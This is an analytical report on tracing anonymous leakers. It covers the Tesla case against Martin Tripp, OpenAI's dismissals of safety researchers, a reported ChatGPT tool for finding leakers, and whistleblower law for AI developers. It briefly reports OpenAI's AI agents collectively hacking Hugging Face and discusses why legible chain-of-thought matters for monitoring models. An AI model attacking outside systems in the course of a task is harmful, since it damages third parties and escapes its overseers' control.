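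Tesla may not have needed any of these methods. The writer mentioned a close friend who had put down $60,000 for a car, and Tesla knew which customers had paid that much. But if such details were made up, they could have led Tesla to suspect an innocent colleague.

### How Tesla found Martin Tripp

Tripp joined Tesla's battery factory near Reno, Nevada, in October 2017 and signed confidentiality agreements. He soon began complaining about how much material his assembly line scrapped. According to *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (US District Court for the District of Nevada, 2020), he told his managers about the problem and emailed Musk twice, and Musk replied at least once, agreeing that scrap needed to come down. Managers disciplined Tripp at least three times for conflicts with coworkers, and on 17 May 2018 they moved him to another line.

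Ten days later he emailed several reporters and asked to remain anonymous. He wrote that Tesla was producing far more scrap than it had disclosed and was further from making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week than Musk claimed. He also wrote that changes to speed up production had caused safety problems, such as smoking batteries. Linette Lopez of Business Insider replied and used his information in articles on 4 and 6 June.

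According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *When Elon Musk Tried to Destroy a Tesla Whistleblower*, the first article reported that the factory was scrapping or reworking 40% of its raw materials, and that a source put the cost at $150 million. Tesla replied that high scrap rates were normal early in production and that no damaged batteries had gone into finished cars.

Musk ordered a search for the source. Tesla's security staff and contractors traced the published figures through the audit logs of the Manufacturing Operating System, which Tesla uses to track production. The logs were especially revealing because Tripp had written his own database queries, and a custom query may have been run by only one person, while many employees may open the same standard report. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Tripp was the only person who had looked up the exact information in the story.

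Before confronting Tripp, Tesla collected laptops from him and a few colleagues, supposedly for a routine update, and examined them. Sean Gouthro, the factory's security manager, also sent a plainclothes guard to watch Tripp. Investigators interviewed him on 14 and 15 June. He at first denied being the source, but confessed two and a half hours into the first interview, when they told him that nobody else had looked up the numbers.

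Late on 17 June, Musk emailed all staff that an employee had committed "extensive and damaging sabotage". Tesla fired Tripp on 19 June and sued him the next day.

### Sabotage or whistleblowing?

Tesla's *Complaint* (2018) accused Tripp of writing software to hack the company's production system and of sending several gigabytes of data to outsiders. It also alleged that he put the software on three colleagues' computers so that it would keep exporting data after he left and make them look guilty. Tesla said he had greatly exaggerated how much scrap it produced and falsely claimed that punctured battery cells had gone into customers' cars. It attributed all this to his anger at being transferred.

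Tripp described himself as a whistleblower who wanted to warn investors, and denied hacking anything (AutoGuide, *Alleged Tesla Saboteur Says He's Actually a Whistleblower*, 2018). He also denied framing anyone. In July he filed a complaint with the SEC (Fortune, 2018), and at the end of the month he countersued Tesla for defamation (Fleishman, *Tesla Ex-Employee Who Says He's a Whistleblower Countersues Company for Defamation*, 2018). The Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation did not cover his dismissal because he complained to the SEC only after he was fired.

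Tripp knew he was not allowed to share the data, and he later admitted this under oath. But he had been raising the problem of scrap inside Tesla before he contacted a reporter, which makes it unlikely that he acted only out of anger at a transfer in May. No court tested the most serious accusation, the alleged framing of colleagues.

### The false report that he was armed

On the day Tesla sued, Tripp emailed Musk about "what's coming to you" for lying to the public and investors. Musk treated this as a threat. That afternoon, someone claiming to be Tripp's friend phoned a Tesla call centre and warned that he was "extremely volatile" and heavily armed. Tesla alerted the police. Musk told a Guardian reporter that, according to the call, Tripp was going to "come back and shoot people", and Tesla's press staff wrote that he planned to "shoot the place up". County sheriff Gerald Antinoro later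 told Bloomberg Businessweek that the caller had not said Tripp was on his way to attack the factory.

Police found Tripp in Reno that evening, unarmed and crying, and told Tesla at 7:19 p.m. that he was not a threat. Tesla still sent its statement to more reporters over the next two days. Antinoro said the company had asked him to issue a press release about the incident after he told it the threat was false. He dropped his inquiry into the call when Tesla declined to make available a colleague of Tripp's who might have placed it.

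### Allegations of surveillance

Gouthro, whom Tesla fired in December 2018, filed his own whistleblower report with the SEC. He alleged that investigators had hacked Tripp's phone, had him followed and misled the police about it. He said he had seen a colleague reading texts and emails that Tripp was sending during breaks in the interview. He also said that private investigators had found Tripp in Reno before the police did, and that his boss had told him not to tell the officers.

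Tesla called the allegations "untrue and sensationalized" and said that Gouthro had raised no concerns until it fired him for poor performance, a reason he disputes. Musk dismissed the surveillance claims as "nuts", according to Gizmodo.

Gouthro's claim about the private investigators is stronger than his claim about hacking, because he said he had called the investigators himself but did not know how his colleague got the messages. Tesla could have read anything Tripp sent through a company account or device without hacking his phone. Following someone is not necessarily illegal, unlike the impersonation that Hewlett-Packard's contractors used. No court has ruled on the allegations.

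Tesla had one source close to Tripp, his friend James Uelmen, a former Tesla employee who volunteered to text him and passed what he learned to the security team. Tripp told Uelmen that he would get some money if he helped Lopez. Musk later claimed on Twitter that Tripp had admitted taking bribes from her, but according to Bloomberg Businessweek, the interview transcript shows that Tripp denied it. Lopez also denied paying him.

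### What the court decided

On 17 September 2020 Judge Miranda Du ruled on the points that she could settle without a trial.

| Question | Tesla's position | Tripp's position | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the leak cause $167 million in losses? | Yes | No | No |
| Did he break Nevada's computer crime law? | Yes, he used data without permission | No, his job gave him access to it | Left for trial |
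| Could Tesla claim $261,919 for its investigation? | Yes | No | Yes, if it proved its case and the costs were reasonable |
| Did Tesla defame him? | No | Yes | No |
| Were his claims about scrap and safety true? | No | Yes | Not decided |

Tesla's expert calculated the $167 million by multiplying two brief falls in the share price, of 20 and 78 cents, by all 170.5 million shares. He conceded that he could not say the articles had caused the falls, and the price had recovered by the next trading day.

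The decision on investigation costs matters more for other sources. Du held that Nevada's law covers unauthorized use of data as well as unauthorized access, and that a company can recover the reasonable costs of investigating a breach. An employee who leaks data they were allowed to open may therefore have to pay for the search that identified them.

Tripp's request for anonymity did not help his defamation claim. Du held that he had become a public figure for this dispute by contacting reporters about a matter of public debate, so he had to prove that Tesla and Musk either knew their statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. She found none of the statements false in substance. She considered "sabotage" at most an exaggeration, and the claim that Tripp had changed Tesla's code close enough to the truth because he had written custom queries. She did not find that he had damaged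 Tesla's systems.

Du also held that the statements about a shooting were true, because Tesla had received a report. This is hard to accept for the statements sent after 7:19 p.m. on 20 June. Readers would have assumed that Tripp might still be dangerous, but Tesla already knew that the police had ruled this out.

The remaining claims never reached trial. Burnson (2020), in *Ex-Tesla employee who tussled with Elon Musk must pay up*, reported that Tripp agreed to pay $400,000 and admitted breaking trade secret law and his confidentiality agreements. He owed another $25,000 for disclosing Tesla's information after a judge ordered him to stop. By then he had dismissed his lawyers and was representing himself. Chiem (2020), in *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla ‘Saboteur’ Feud*, reported that Du approved the settlement. The $400,000 was more than Tesla said it had spent on the investigation,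 but about 0.24% of the losses it had blamed on him.

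## OpenAI's leak investigations, 2024–2026

OpenAI reportedly has a version of ChatGPT that can check a news story against much of what its staff write. Tesla's investigators, by comparison, found Martin Tripp by checking published figures against the logs of one production system. OpenAI has also dismissed at least five researchers over suspected leaks or mishandled information: Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, and Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. No public evidence connects the tool to any of these dismissals.

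Korbak, Balesni and Wang worked on AI safety and believe OpenAI dismissed them for it. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information but has not disclosed what the information was. No court or regulator is publicly known to have examined the dispute.

### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

The 2024 dismissals first became public through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, OpenAI fired the two men after an internal investigation, and it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, though Izmailov had since moved to research on reasoning.

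OpenAI had been preparing for some months to look for leakers. In November 2023 its board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a series of leaks followed. By mid-January 2024, Futurism reported, the company was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" to analyse unusual activity by its staff.

Aschenbrenner disputes the accusation. He says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, six months before his dismissal, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says OpenAI told him he was being fired, rather than warned, "because of the security memo", according to the newsletter post *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*.

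He had written that memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", in 2023 to warn that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He gave it to some board members after an outsider hacked into OpenAI, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. If his account is right, OpenAI punished him for the shared document, and did so more severely because he had warned the board about security.

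OpenAI's side consists only of the reported accusation, and the newsletter's author had seen no denial of what Aschenbrenner said. The lack of a known denial is weak evidence for his account, because employers often refuse to discuss dismissals. Izmailov does not appear to have given a public account.

### The reported leak-finding tool

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff use a "special version" of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff give the chatbot the text of published articles about the company's internal affairs. The chatbot, which can read internal documents, email and Slack messages, suggests which files or channels contained the published information and shows who had access to them. The Information's report relies on one unnamed source, and nobody is known to have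 been caught this way.

The same basic method led to Reality Winner, when the NSA used a print log to narrow the suspects to six people. But the agency already knew which document had leaked, because The Intercept had sent it a copy. A company that has only a reporter's summary must first work out which of its files the information came from, and a language model makes that step much easier.

If staff sent 200,000 Slack messages in the month before an article appeared, a person who spent five seconds on each would need 278 hours, or about seven working weeks, to read them. A keyword search would be faster, but it could miss messages that the reporter had paraphrased. For example, an article might say a launch slipped because the new model "kept ignoring its instructions", when the original message mentioned "regressions in instruction-following". A language model can match the two by meaning.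 Paraphrasing would have defeated the spacing code in Tesla's emails, but it gives a source little protection against this kind of search.

Companies also search more often when each search takes less work. A company that needs seven weeks for each search will investigate only the worst leaks, while one with a tool can check every article about itself. If each search had a 5% chance of pointing to the wrong person, four searches a year would produce one false suspicion every five years, and 200 searches a year would produce ten every year.

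Automation cannot distinguish between people who have the same access. The tool reportedly shows who could open a file, which is less informative than a log of who did. If 1,500 people could open a file, the tool would return 1,500 names. It would work especially badly at a company that shares information widely. According to the Reuters report, anyone at OpenAI who could access its code could see technical details of many projects, because the company kept most of its code in one place. The tool would not help trace a secret that someone overheard, and it could wrongly identify a file on the same subject as the source.

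As described, the tool compares facts, not writing styles. Style would help little with a news article, because the words are the reporter's. It could help more with an anonymous letter to the board, because the tool already has access to all employees' Slack messages and emails. The 2026 experiment by Lermen and colleagues gives some idea of the risk, though a one-page letter would be harder to match than the long comment histories they used.

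### The article about Astra

The 2026 dismissals followed an argument about how AI models should reason. Most of the detail comes from a *Wall Street Journal* article of 23 October, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Since late 2024, OpenAI has sold models that write out their reasoning on a scratchpad, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read the scratchpad to check what a model is planning. OpenAI's researchers did so after hundreds of the company's AI agents worked together in July 2026 to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model that did more of its thinking without writing it down might be more capable, but it would be harder to monitor.

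Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged developers to preserve the readable scratchpad. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

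Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for a different reason. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and had made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outside groups, while Korbak complained that METR would not get enough access.

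On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki publicly called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

The article was about the danger the three researchers talked about most, and they knew an outsider who shared their concern. Those facts might draw suspicion to them, but both would have been just as true if somebody else had leaked. West Suffolk Hospital made a similar mistake when it treated doctors' open complaints about a colleague as a reason to suspect them of writing an anonymous letter. It is not known whether OpenAI reasoned this way.

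### The personal phones

In September OpenAI's security investigators called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others. The company suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Investigators asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him.

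The officers saw that some of the researchers had set messages in those chats to disappear after a chosen time. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal dates the firings to 1 October. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

According to Balesni, OpenAI suspected that a researcher had told Greenblatt about the designs and that Greenblatt had told The Information. The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Even if Greenblatt had been the site's source, he might have learned about the designs from someone other than the researchers. But OpenAI could justifiably have dismissed a researcher who gave him secret designs without permission, whether or not he passed them on.

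The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking unless few innocent researchers use the setting. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a 10% chance that a particular researcher had leaked, and that 90% of leakers would use the setting. If 60% of innocent colleagues also use it, finding it on the researcher's phone raises the chance to only about 14%. If 10% of them use it, finding it raises the chance to 50%. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. OpenAI could have tested that claim by asking how many of its other researchers use them.

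OpenAI still had a reasonable complaint, because Korbak was its contact with an outside investigator and the company cannot check what he disclosed in messages that no longer exist. Those messages might also have cleared him. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing-message setting as a reason for firing them. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

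OpenAI asked its employees directly, which was far more honest than Hewlett-Packard's pretexting and gave them a chance to refuse. It is unclear from the published accounts what would have happened to an employee who refused. If she expects to lose her job for refusing, she hardly has a free choice. Her phone may also contain messages to a lawyer, a doctor or a regulator, and even if investigators intend to read only one conversation, she has to trust them not to read the others.

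### What OpenAI and the researchers say

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It also alleged a pattern of misconduct in how they handled company research, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, in which they denied leaking to The Information and said such abrupt dismissals were discouraging staff from speaking up.

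OpenAI answered the next day in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The company claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Each describes a different spoken one.

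| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organizations | He had permission, and he removed sensitive details |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access and failed to remove it when she asked |

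Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Wang, a program manager, had received the email access for recruiting. Wang says she asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal. She says that in September she mistakenly opened a sensitive email to the executive, reported it immediately and shared its contents with nobody. OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company had no problem with the access itself, but did not explain what the problem was.

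Wang's case does not fit the theory about Greenblatt very well, because opening an executive's email is a different kind of offence from telling an outsider about a model's design. The investigators may have found a separate breach while looking for the leaker. A broad enough search of anyone's phone, messages and mailbox will probably turn up a broken rule, which gives an employer a convenient reason to dismiss someone it already wants to remove. That doesn't show OpenAI wanted to dismiss Wang, but it makes the company's failure to explain the breach more important.

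OpenAI tolerated a good deal of criticism from its staff. The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post by Korbak, who wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI will kill all humans at more than 10% while working there. These posts are evidence against the idea that OpenAI fired people merely for expressing alarm, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that it fired them for working too closely with outside auditors.

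### What would settle it

Neither side disputes that OpenAI investigated a leak, that the three researchers had outside contacts, that some of them used disappearing messages, or that they had argued inside the company for safer designs. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers shared secrets and why OpenAI dismissed them.

Someone could answer much of the first question from documents, by comparing the proposal Balesni sent to Greenblatt with what OpenAI considered secret and checking whether the company had given him permission. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. In Wang's case, the useful records would be her request to have the access removed, the mailbox's log and her report of the mistake.

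The second question is harder, because a real breach and a bad motive can coexist, as Aschenbrenner's account of his own dismissal illustrates. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. The researchers' account would look much stronger if OpenAI had only warned a less outspoken engineer for using Signal with an outside partner, and OpenAI's account would look much stronger if it had fired that engineer too. It would also help to know whether anyone proposed dismissing the three before the security team looked at their phones.

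The dismissals may also have been a mistake rather than retaliation. After the *Journal*'s article appeared, Balesni wrote that part of him hoped the affair was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That is quite plausible, given that the company had spent the summer dealing with rogue agents.

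OpenAI holds most of these records, so its vagueness counts somewhat against it. It may have legal reasons to stay quiet, as thezvi acknowledges, but it could let an independent lawyer read the file and publish only a conclusion. The newsletter found that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, while current employees said nothing publicly. Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, accused the company of repeatedly giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch knows the subject because he helps AI whistleblowers, but that work also means he isn't neutral.

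### The security case for looking

In October 2026, US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors charged him with planting an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by Reuters, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture, and he used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The allegations are unproven, but they illustrate how tools for searching a company's files can help a spy as well as a security team.

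Other cases support the concern. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 took details about its GPT-4 model. In July 2026 three researchers from the cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI used a rival company's model to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and then into some of OpenAI's internal systems. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee accused of stealing thousands of pages about Google's AI technology on behalf of China.

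Model designs are particularly hard to protect because the idea behind a new one may fit in a single text message, whereas the numerical values that make up a finished model fill very large files, so copying them is likely to leave traces. In October 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems and told its own employees to share information with them, but it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI therefore had good reason to care what its researchers told an outside expert about designs, even one who wanted to make AI safer.

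Anthropic's agreement also shows how a company can protect that information with a clear rule, since an Anthropic employee who talks to METR knows which subject to avoid. Korbak, Balesni and Wang asked OpenAI for rules of this kind in their letter, so that nobody would have to guess "where the shifting lines now are". If OpenAI had already given them an equally clear rule, publishing it would strengthen its case considerably.

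The security argument is weaker as a defence of the leak-finding tool, because the tool starts from a published article and spies do not send stolen designs to news sites. Limiting access to secrets helps against both spies and leakers. OpenAI has restricted access to some sensitive work, and in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security, according to one person in the Reuters report. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that some employees had warned about lax security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Aschenbrenner's memo was one of those warnings.

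Restricting information to fewer people makes honest whistleblowers easier to identify. If only twelve people know about a dangerous design, an anonymous complaint about it has at most twelve likely authors.

### After the *Journal*'s account

By late November 2026, there was no public sign that the three researchers had sued or that officials had opened an inquiry into their dismissals, though a confidential complaint can't be ruled out. US regulators were unlikely to intervene, according to an October wire report in NDTV, *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

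California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attacks by its agents. He alleges that the company tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and obstructed his investigation, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had been transparent about the attacks and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has. Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they are obvious potential witnesses if the case goes ahead.

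The main policy change concerned outside evaluators. On 12 September, Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their departure to back out. thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The evaluators can see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to some researchers. They cannot read Slack, and their assignments are short. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks.

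All three researchers called this a retreat from Altman's pledge. They are right about the level of access, since an employee can read Slack and talk to any colleague. The agreements do show that OpenAI did not use the dismissals to end its work with METR, one of the researchers' stated fears.

### What this means for anonymous reporters

Korbak, Balesni and Wang are not known to have made an anonymous report. They argued for their views under their own names, and OpenAI says it was looking into the handling of sensitive information. The case still matters to an employee who wants to report anonymously, because she would probably take the same precautions that the security team found on their phones. She might contact an outside expert through an encrypted app with disappearing messages. If her employer treats those precautions as suspicious, she can explain them only by revealing that she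 was making a report.

Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organizations or raise safety concerns. No survey has tested this, and he has an interest in saying it, but it would be surprising if three dismissals without a public explanation had no such effect. Wang worries in particular that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors the truth.

The new agreements may add to that fear. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose OpenAI lets Apollo speak to eight researchers, and one of them says privately that a safety test was skipped. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this, the company learns that one of the eight probably mentioned it. Apollo could protect the researcher by first finding evidence of the skipped test in the records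 and citing only those. If the records contain no such evidence, Apollo must either drop the claim or ask OpenAI and expose all eight to suspicion.

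## AI developers' reporting rules tested against the cases

None of the main whistleblowing laws that apply or may soon apply to AI developers expressly forbids a company from looking for the author of an anonymous report. California's law, the European Union's whistleblower directive and a bill in the US Congress mostly restrict what the company may do to the author after identifying them. Barclays' policy in 2016 was stricter, allowing a search only if the bank's whistleblowing team had found a report false and malicious, but Jes Staley did not follow it.

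### California's anonymous channel

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law's safety and transparency rules, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack.

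Covered employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. California's general whistleblower statute protects other employees who report breaches of the law, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

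Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

As LawAI notes, the law does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify people who use this channel. The channel may make that easier if only covered employees can use it. If 150 of a company's 4,000 employees were covered, any report through the channel would narrow the people who could have written it to those 150, regardless of its contents. That provides 4.7 of the 12 bits of information needed to identify one person among the 4,000.

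SB 53 also leaves a gap in protection for employees whose company identifies them. An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she can sue over retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for that belief. A researcher who misreads a chart and honestly reports a danger that isn't there has used the channel properly, but SB 53 may give her no claim if the company finds out who she is and dismisses her.

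Even when an employee has a good retaliation claim, the official penalty may be small. LawAI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of $500 million in revenue, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the law's transparency rules. The employee's own lawsuit is a more serious deterrent because it can lead to damages and a court order.

### The European directive and the AI Act

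The European Union's directive protects more people than SB 53. OpenAI (2026) restates the directive's main terms, which cover contractors, former employees, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders, among others, in an appendix to its *Raising Concerns Policy*. The directive requires confidentiality unless the reporter consents to a disclosure or the law requires one.

The directive also protects anonymous reporters if a company later identifies them. The duty of confidentiality does more to prevent them from being identified, because it limits who can see clues to their identity.

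The Information reports that the EU's AI Act specifically requires whistleblower protection at AI companies. OpenAI's appendix covers reports of potential breaches of any applicable EU law, which would include the Act. An employee who reports a dangerous model that breaks no rule has weaker protection, although some countries have broader coverage. For Ireland, the appendix also covers reports of actions that endanger health, safety or the environment.

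### The bill in Congress

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employer could not "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass" or otherwise discriminate against an AI worker for a lawful report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a suitable person inside the company. A worker who won a case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could remove these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

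The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology.

This threshold is lower than California's. Suppose an employee had foreseen OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face in July 2026 and warned the attorney general. If the planned test broke no law, SB 53 would protect her only if she was a covered employee and had reasonable cause to fear harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the same incident to argue for the broader federal test in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They advocate for the legislation, but their reading of the thresholds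 matches both texts.

The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, and U.S. Senate records show that it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block.

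In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that a House proposal would replace state safety laws for frontier AI, including California's SB 53, with federal rules. It is unclear whether the proposal would remove SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which are in the state's labor code.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's reporting policy, revised on 12 January 2026, applies to employees, interns, contractors and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". They may report misconduct or safety concerns through an anonymous Integrity Line, which the compliance team manages, and may go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

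OpenAI promises to "respect your request for anonymity" when someone reports a safety concern anonymously, and says it has "no way to access the metadata" of anonymous reports made through the reporting line. Investigators can ask the author of a report for more information or a meeting, but only through the line, and the author can refuse.

The first promise could reasonably be read as ruling out a search, but the policy does not do so explicitly. The second covers only one kind of trace, and the content of a report can still identify its author. OpenAI's security staff also reportedly have a tool that can compare a text with internal messages and documents.

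A reporting channel can itself expose the people who use it. In 2026, hackers obtained more than 8.3 million records from the crime-tip service P3, including personal information about people who had sent tips, according to Straight Arrow News' *Millions of ‘anonymous’ crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack*.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reviewed the December 2025 version and found that it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety commitments, and leaves other misconduct to policies that the company had not published. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX software. Research partners and outside evaluators seem able to use the channel too, though SB 53 does not require that they have access. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*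 describes an anonymous channel limited to breaches of those safety commitments, alongside a forum for general concerns and an emergency alert system.

Three other large developers, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published no whistleblowing policy by mid-2026, according to AIWI.

### Five questions

Anthropic's policy covers only one set of commitments. The other four texts are broad enough to compare.

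| Question | SB 53 | EU directive | US bill | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it forbid attempts to identify an anonymous reporter? | No, only retaliation and rules that block reports | Not expressly, but staff must keep the identity confidential | No, only retaliation | Not expressly, but OpenAI promises to respect anonymity |
| Who may authorize an exception, and why? | It names nobody | It names nobody for searches; disclosure needs consent or a legal duty | It names nobody | It names nobody |
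| Does it keep out a person whom the report accuses? | Only from the duty to share reports each quarter | Only authorized staff may learn who reported | No | OpenAI checks for conflicts before assigning a misconduct report |
| Must the company record attempts and report them to the board or a regulator? | No | No | No | No |
| Does it cover contractors, former staff and outside researchers? | No, employees only | Contractors and former staff; researchers only if they have a working link to the company | Contractors and former staff; researchers only if the company pays them | Anyone providing services; former staff in the EU |

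The second row is effectively blank because rules that do not forbid searches need no exceptions. Whoever has the power to order a search therefore decides whether to hold one. OpenAI's policy does not protect reports that the author knows to be false or misleading, but it does not specify who decides what an anonymous author knew. Barclays had at least assigned that decision to a particular team.

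OpenAI's procedure for misconduct reports includes a check for conflicts of interest, but its separate procedure for safety concerns does not. Under the safety procedure, the compliance team reviews the concern with experts and may pass it to senior leaders, a safety advisory group or a committee of the board. If the concern is about a senior leader's decision, that leader may well receive it.

### If a chief executive wanted to trace a letter

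Suppose the board of an AI laboratory receives an unsigned letter claiming that the chief executive hid a failed safety test. The chief executive asks the security team to find out who wrote it.

SB 53 probably wouldn't stop an executive accused in an anonymous letter from searching for its author. The company doesn't have to send him the report in its quarterly update, but he can still hear about the letter from a board member and order a search. The update may also come too late to alert the other directors. Staley's second search at Barclays lasted less than four weeks, so it could have begun and ended between two updates.

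The author could argue that a company does not let employees report "anonymously" if it then tries to identify them. This is a sensible reading of the law, but it would be easier to apply to a report made through the official channel than to a letter sent to the board. She could also ask a court for an order against the company, and the judge would have to consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. But she would first need to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law, and trying to identify her may not by itself count as a violation. She would also have to notify the company of her request, which could reveal her identity.

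In the European Union, the staff who handle reports would have to withhold from the chief executive any information that might identify the author. For a letter, this could include the envelope, the handwriting or details that only a few people knew. This duty is the strongest obstacle in any of the three laws, but it would protect the author less if the chief executive already had the letter, as Staley did.

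The US bill would apply only once the chief executive threatened, harassed or punished someone for reporting. A warning like the one West Suffolk Hospital sent to doctors who refused to give fingerprints might qualify as a threat. But the bill bans retaliation "because of" something the person did, and an innocent suspect has not reported anything. SB 53 has the same weakness, since it bans punishing an employee "for disclosing" information. Someone the company mistook for the author would probably have to rely on other laws.

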